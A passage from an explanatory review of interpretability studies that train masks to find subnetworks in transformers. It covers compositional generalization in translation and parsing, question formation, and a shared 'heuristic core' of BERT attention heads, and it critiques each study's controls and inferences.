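Subnetworks of this size also provide little evidence about where a solution is located. The masks kept more weights in the decoder than in the encoder, and more in deeper layers, but this was mostly true for both tasks and both positions, so the distribution doesn't identify a part of the model that handles indirect objects in particular.

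The study reports no control for what the masks can learn, such as training them on a random model. Its checks concern the erasure method used in the next step. A random model would be a weak comparison, because the trained model can already translate and needs to handle only one more construction. Testing the masks on an invented rule would be more informative. For example, researchers could change the correct translations so that a phrase attached to an indirect object always goes to the end of the Japanese sentence. No model could have learned this rule from the original data, so if a mask reached 90 percent on it too, the published gains would not be evidence of a hidden ability.

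One could also train the mask on indirect objects and test it on subjects. A mask that had uncovered a general rule for attaching phrases should improve performance on both. Kumon and Yanaka leave the cells for this test blank in their results table.

Some of the results suggest that the masks were limited by what the model had learned. In parsing, a mask trained on examples of the subject pattern reached only 12.4 percent on that pattern, so examples alone were not enough. Accuracy on familiar sentences stayed above 94 percent even though the masks were trained only on new ones, so the masks seem to have preserved most of the model's existing procedure. A hidden ability would explain this, but so would a small adaptation of a model that already handled everything except one construction.

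### Erasing syntax from the subnetwork

Kumon and Yanaka then tested whether the better subnetworks rely on syntax. They used LEACE, a 2023 method that changes a model's vectors as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting a chosen property. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a word begins a phrase, LEACE gives words with the property and words without it the same average vector. They applied it to every layer from first to last, so that information still present in a later layer would be erased there too.

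They erased information about constituency (where phrases begin and end) and dependency (the grammatical relations between words). They also tried narrower erasures, such as removing only the boundaries of phrases attached to indirect objects.

For indirect objects, erasing all constituency information reduced the subnetworks' accuracy to almost zero. Erasing all dependency information did the same in parsing but not in translation. Erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects reduced accuracy less. Kumon and Yanaka argue that a compositional solution should fail completely without this information. They conclude that the subnetworks rely partly on syntax and partly on some non-compositional method.

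The experiment doesn't identify the other method. Kumon and Yanaka count any solution that doesn't use these syntactic features as non-compositional, so the label covers everything from a shortcut based on word order to a syntactic rule in an unexpected form. For example, a model with a fully general rule might represent "this phrase belongs to the noun before it" in the same way for every noun, and separately represent which noun is the indirect object. Erasing the combination of the two could leave enough of each for a correct answer, and the rule would then be labeled non-compositional even though it is highly compositional.

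LEACE also removes only information that a linear classifier can detect. Kumon and Yanaka checked for leftovers by training linear classifiers on the vectors after erasure, and in nearly every case the classifiers failed to label even one whole sentence correctly. This confirms that the linear information was largely gone, but a linear classifier cannot detect syntax encoded nonlinearly. The collapse after erasing all constituency information is better evidence that the models use mostly linear information.

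In the arithmetic models, amnesic probing removed other information the model needed along with the erased variable. Kumon and Yanaka also checked for this problem by testing whether a linear classifier could still translate the content words one by one, which requires no syntax. For the indirect-object subnetwork, the share of sentences with every content word right fell only from 87.9 to 83.8 percent after they erased constituency, and it didn't fall at all after they erased dependency. The damage to full translation therefore isn't due to a general loss of word meaning.

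Their comparison of the two tasks is hard to follow. They report that erasing syntax did less damage in parsing than in translation. They infer from this that the models relied on syntax more in parsing, but less damage in this test should mean less reliance.

Erasing only the boundaries of phrases attached to subjects reduced accuracy almost as much as erasing all constituency information, so the subnetwork seems to use the relevant syntax when it gets sentences with these phrases right. But erasing the boundaries of phrases attached to direct objects improved accuracy considerably, especially in parsing. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork had tied prepositional phrases too closely to direct objects, and that this limited its performance on subjects.

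LEACE uses syntactic labels and has no access to the correct translations or formulas, so it cannot have produced the improvement by learning the task from answers, as a mask can. But mask training may have built the ability that LEACE released, since the reported improvement was in the subnetwork. Applying the same erasure to the full model would test this. If the full model's accuracy on subject phrases rose from zero without any mask, the model must already have had some ability that its reliance on direct objects was blocking.

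#### Changes over 500 epochs

Kumon and Yanaka also searched for subnetworks at different points during the models' 500 training epochs (passes through the data). Accuracy rose quickly on familiar sentences but slowly on new ones. In translation with indirect objects, the subnetwork kept improving through all 500 epochs, while the full model improved only slightly. This difference was much less noticeable in parsing.

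They then repeated the erasures on the translation subnetworks from each stage. With certain syntactic information removed, accuracy was mostly stable after epoch 200, while the intact subnetwork kept improving. They infer that the model learned the non-compositional method early and the syntactic one gradually. The later gains do seem to depend on syntax. It is less clear whether they reflect a growing hidden algorithm or weights that became easier for a mask to adapt, because each stage required training a new mask on the same construction.

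In a final experiment, Kumon and Yanaka improved the full model without a mask by adding training sentences in which relative clauses, such as "who sang", attached to direct and indirect objects. These sentences provide evidence that whatever can modify a direct object can also modify an indirect one. The full model's accuracy on prepositional phrases attached to indirect objects improved by about 40 percent in both tasks. Accuracy after the narrower erasure improved only slightly, so most of the gain depended on the relevant syntax. The architecture can evidently learn to use syntax in its actual answers if the training data contain such evidence.

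### Two rules for forming questions

Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, also trained masks on new sentence types, but with far fewer mask entries and with controls. Their main task was to turn statements into questions. For example, "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules give this result. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence.

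The hierarchical rule turns "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the linear rule turns it into "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" Ahuja and colleagues trained transformers on 50,000 questions that fit both rules and 50,000 sentences to copy. Some of the copied sentences had the same structure as the walrus sentence, so the models had seen this structure but never had to turn it into a question.

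The models had six layers of eight heads, so a mask over heads had 48 entries. Masks trained with hard concrete on the choice of the first auxiliary, and a removed head contributed zero. After 15,000 training steps, one model chose the correct auxiliary for only 30 percent of the new sentences. Ahuja and colleagues trained three masks on it:

| Examples used to train the mask | Training goal | Accuracy on new sentences (%) |
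|---|---|---|
| The original training data | Right answers | 23 |
| 100 new sentences | Right answers | 100 |
| The original data and 100 new sentences | Right answers on the original data, wrong ones on the new sentences | 0 |

The last subnetwork still scored 100 percent on familiar sentences, and Ahuja and colleagues describe it as equivalent to the linear rule. Accuracy alone doesn't quite establish this, because the models choose among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't", so a wrong answer isn't necessarily the first auxiliary in the sentence. Counting how often the subnetwork picks the first auxiliary would show whether it follows the linear rule.

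An arbitrary label with four possible values takes two bits, so a mask with 48 entries is guaranteed to fit at most 24 such labels. The mask was trained on 100 sentences and worked on a test set of 10,000, so it must have selected a general rule.

A subnetwork can be perfect even when the full model usually fails. Suppose one head adds 2 to the score of the first auxiliary and another adds 1 to the score of the main verb's auxiliary. The full model follows the linear rule because the first head has the larger effect. Removing that head is enough to make the model follow the hierarchical rule. The second head already computed which auxiliary belongs to the main verb, so the mask did not have to add that ability. It is reasonable to call the ability hidden in such a case.

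#### Models that should contain only one rule

The masks failed on networks with random weights. This is a modest result, because choosing among 48 random heads offers few ways to build a working subnetwork. In a more informative control, Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the training data and trained a new model. They found no linear subnetwork in it, even after trying 128 combinations of mask-training settings. When they instead added examples that fit only the linear rule, they found no fully accurate hierarchical subnetwork.

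The control models have the same architecture and vocabulary as the original models and can form ordinary questions. If head masks could build either rule from general language skills, they should have succeeded on the controls too. Their failure is good evidence that the original models contained components for both rules. The added examples may have removed useful components by penalizing one rule directly, but this would still support the conclusion, because the mask would then depend on components that training can remove. Kumon and Yanaka's study has no equivalent control, such as a model whose training data contradict the general rule for attaching phrases.

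Ahuja and colleagues also searched for subnetworks every 1,000 steps. The linear subnetwork appeared at about step 6,000 and the hierarchical one at about step 9,000, when the full model got only 5 percent of the new sentences right. The full model moved towards the hierarchical rule over the rest of training, but for most of that time the researchers could still find both subnetworks with masks. At the end of training, the models averaged roughly 75 percent on new sentences, but some runs reached 100 percent and others ended much lower.

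An early hierarchical subnetwork might therefore be a sign that the full model will later adopt the rule. Researchers could test this by comparing the runs that ended at 100 percent with those that did not. If both kinds contained the subnetwork at step 9,000, finding it would show that the components existed, but not whether the model would later use them.

Models with 4, 8 or 16 heads per layer gave similar results. With only one head per layer, the searches for both subnetworks failed on average, although these models generalized somewhat better than those with four heads, at about 70 percent compared with 60. Ahuja and colleagues do not explain why the searches failed. One factor may be that six heads in total allow only 64 masks. A single head can also contribute to both rules, and a mask over whole heads cannot separate them.

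### Shared heads in fine-tuned BERT

Two masks that produce different rules can select overlapping mechanisms. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, tested whether subnetworks that generalize differently are separate or share components. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, froze its weights, and trained masks over its 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward blocks. They avoided masks over single weights because these can find subnetworks that behave quite differently from the full model. They trained the masks to match the full model's predictions and replaced the output of each removed component with its average value.

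BERT can do well on ordinary examples of this task by answering "yes" when the two sentences share many words. The HANS test set contains sentence pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor advised the president" does not imply "The president advised the doctor", and "If the artist slept, the actor ran" does not imply "The actor ran."

Bhaskar and colleagues trained 12 masks with different random seeds, each removing half of the components. All the subnetworks were within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary examples, but their accuracy on the "if" sentences ranged from 4.1 to 50.2 percent. Two of them illustrate how differently they generalized:

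| Model | Swapped subject and object (%) | "If" sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7 | 33.0 |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5 | 50.2 |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4 | 18.0 |

Subnetwork 5 scores 17 points higher than the full model on the "if" sentences, although training did not reward its mask for outperforming the full model, and 67 points lower on the swapped sentences. The correct answer to all of these test sentences is "no", so a subnetwork can gain on one construction just by answering "yes" to it less often. Choosing the best of 12 subnetworks after the test also favors lucky results. A moderate gain on one construction is therefore poor evidence of a hidden rule, though this kind of luck is very unlikely to produce the perfect scores in the question experiment.

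Overall, removing more components made generalization worse. With 70 percent removed, the subnetworks still scored 74 to 76 percent on ordinary examples, but nearly all of them failed on nearly all the difficult constructions. No subnetwork with more than 30 percent removed generalized as well as the full model. These results differ from those on questions and prepositional phrases partly because of the training goal. Bhaskar and colleagues did not search for the subnetwork that generalizes best, so their results don't rule out one that generalizes better than those they found.

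#### Evidence against separate rivals

Research on small arithmetic models had suggested that generalization comes from competition between subnetworks. On this account, a large subnetwork memorizes the training data, a smaller one implements the general rule, and the model eventually switches from the first to the second. Bhaskar and colleagues reasoned that if this account were right, the competing subnetworks should share no components, and the model's effective size should shrink when it starts to generalize. They define effective size as the size of the smallest subnetwork whose accuracy is within 3 points of the full model's on a given dataset.

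Both predictions failed. Nine attention heads were present in every subnetwork, including those that did not generalize at all. If 12 masks each kept a random 30 percent of the heads, the expected number of heads common to all 12 would be

$$144 \times 0.3^{12} \approx 0.00008.$$

The same nine heads were already in the subnetworks from just before BERT began to generalize. As it generalized, its effective size rose sharply on the difficult sentences but stayed about the same on ordinary examples. BERT seems to have added components to an existing set instead of switching to a different one.

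Bhaskar and colleagues call the nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them mostly attend to words that occur in both sentences, the information the shortcut depends on. Several others attend to neighboring words or to the marker that separates the sentences. A second BERT, fine-tuned to recognize paraphrases, had a core of eight heads, five of which were also in the first core. These heads may already have detected repeated words before fine-tuning.

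Removing one core head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on the swapped sentences from 86.7 to 45.4 percent, while accuracy on ordinary examples fell by only 0.4 points. Removing a single head from outside the core lowered accuracy on the swapped sentences by 0.5 points on average. With three core heads removed together, accuracy was 3.6 percent on the swapped sentences and 80.4 percent on ordinary examples. These results suggest that the core does more than implement the shortcut, because otherwise removing it should make the model less dependent on shared words. The heads that help the model resist the shortcut seem to depend on the core's output.

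On the swapped sentences, the three heads together account for a loss of 83.1 points, more than the 75.8 points their separate losses add up to. On the "if" sentences, the combined loss is only 12.9 points, while the separate losses add up to 21.1. Bhaskar and colleagues' description of the combined damage as greater than the sum of the separate effects therefore doesn't hold for the "if" sentences.

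The shared core is strong evidence against fully separate subnetworks in this model, but some competition is still possible. Any method of comparing two sentences has to identify the words they share, so a shortcut and a better rule could use the same heads for that step and then compete in later layers. Similarly, Ahuja and colleagues' two subnetworks in the question models may share heads that identify the auxiliaries and differ only in those that choose between them. If so, removing the shared heads from the full model would disable both rules, while removing the heads specific to one rule should leave the other intact.

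Hu, Shi and Linzen studied a related question in *Compositional Cores: Persistent Attention Patterns in Compositionally Generalizing Subnetworks* (2024). BlackboxNLP 2024, a workshop on interpreting language models, lists it as a poster with no paper in the proceedings. Kumon and Yanaka cite it as an example of finding subnetworks that generalize compositionally. The title suggests that some attention patterns persist in such subnetworks, which would fit the idea of a shared core.

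Bhaskar and colleagues found similar results in RoBERTa and GPT-2, with some differences in GPT-2, but caution that models with 7 billion or more weights may generalize differently. Their results imply that, in the models they tested, deleting the heads associated with a shortcut won't make the model more reliable, because its better predictions depend on those heads too.
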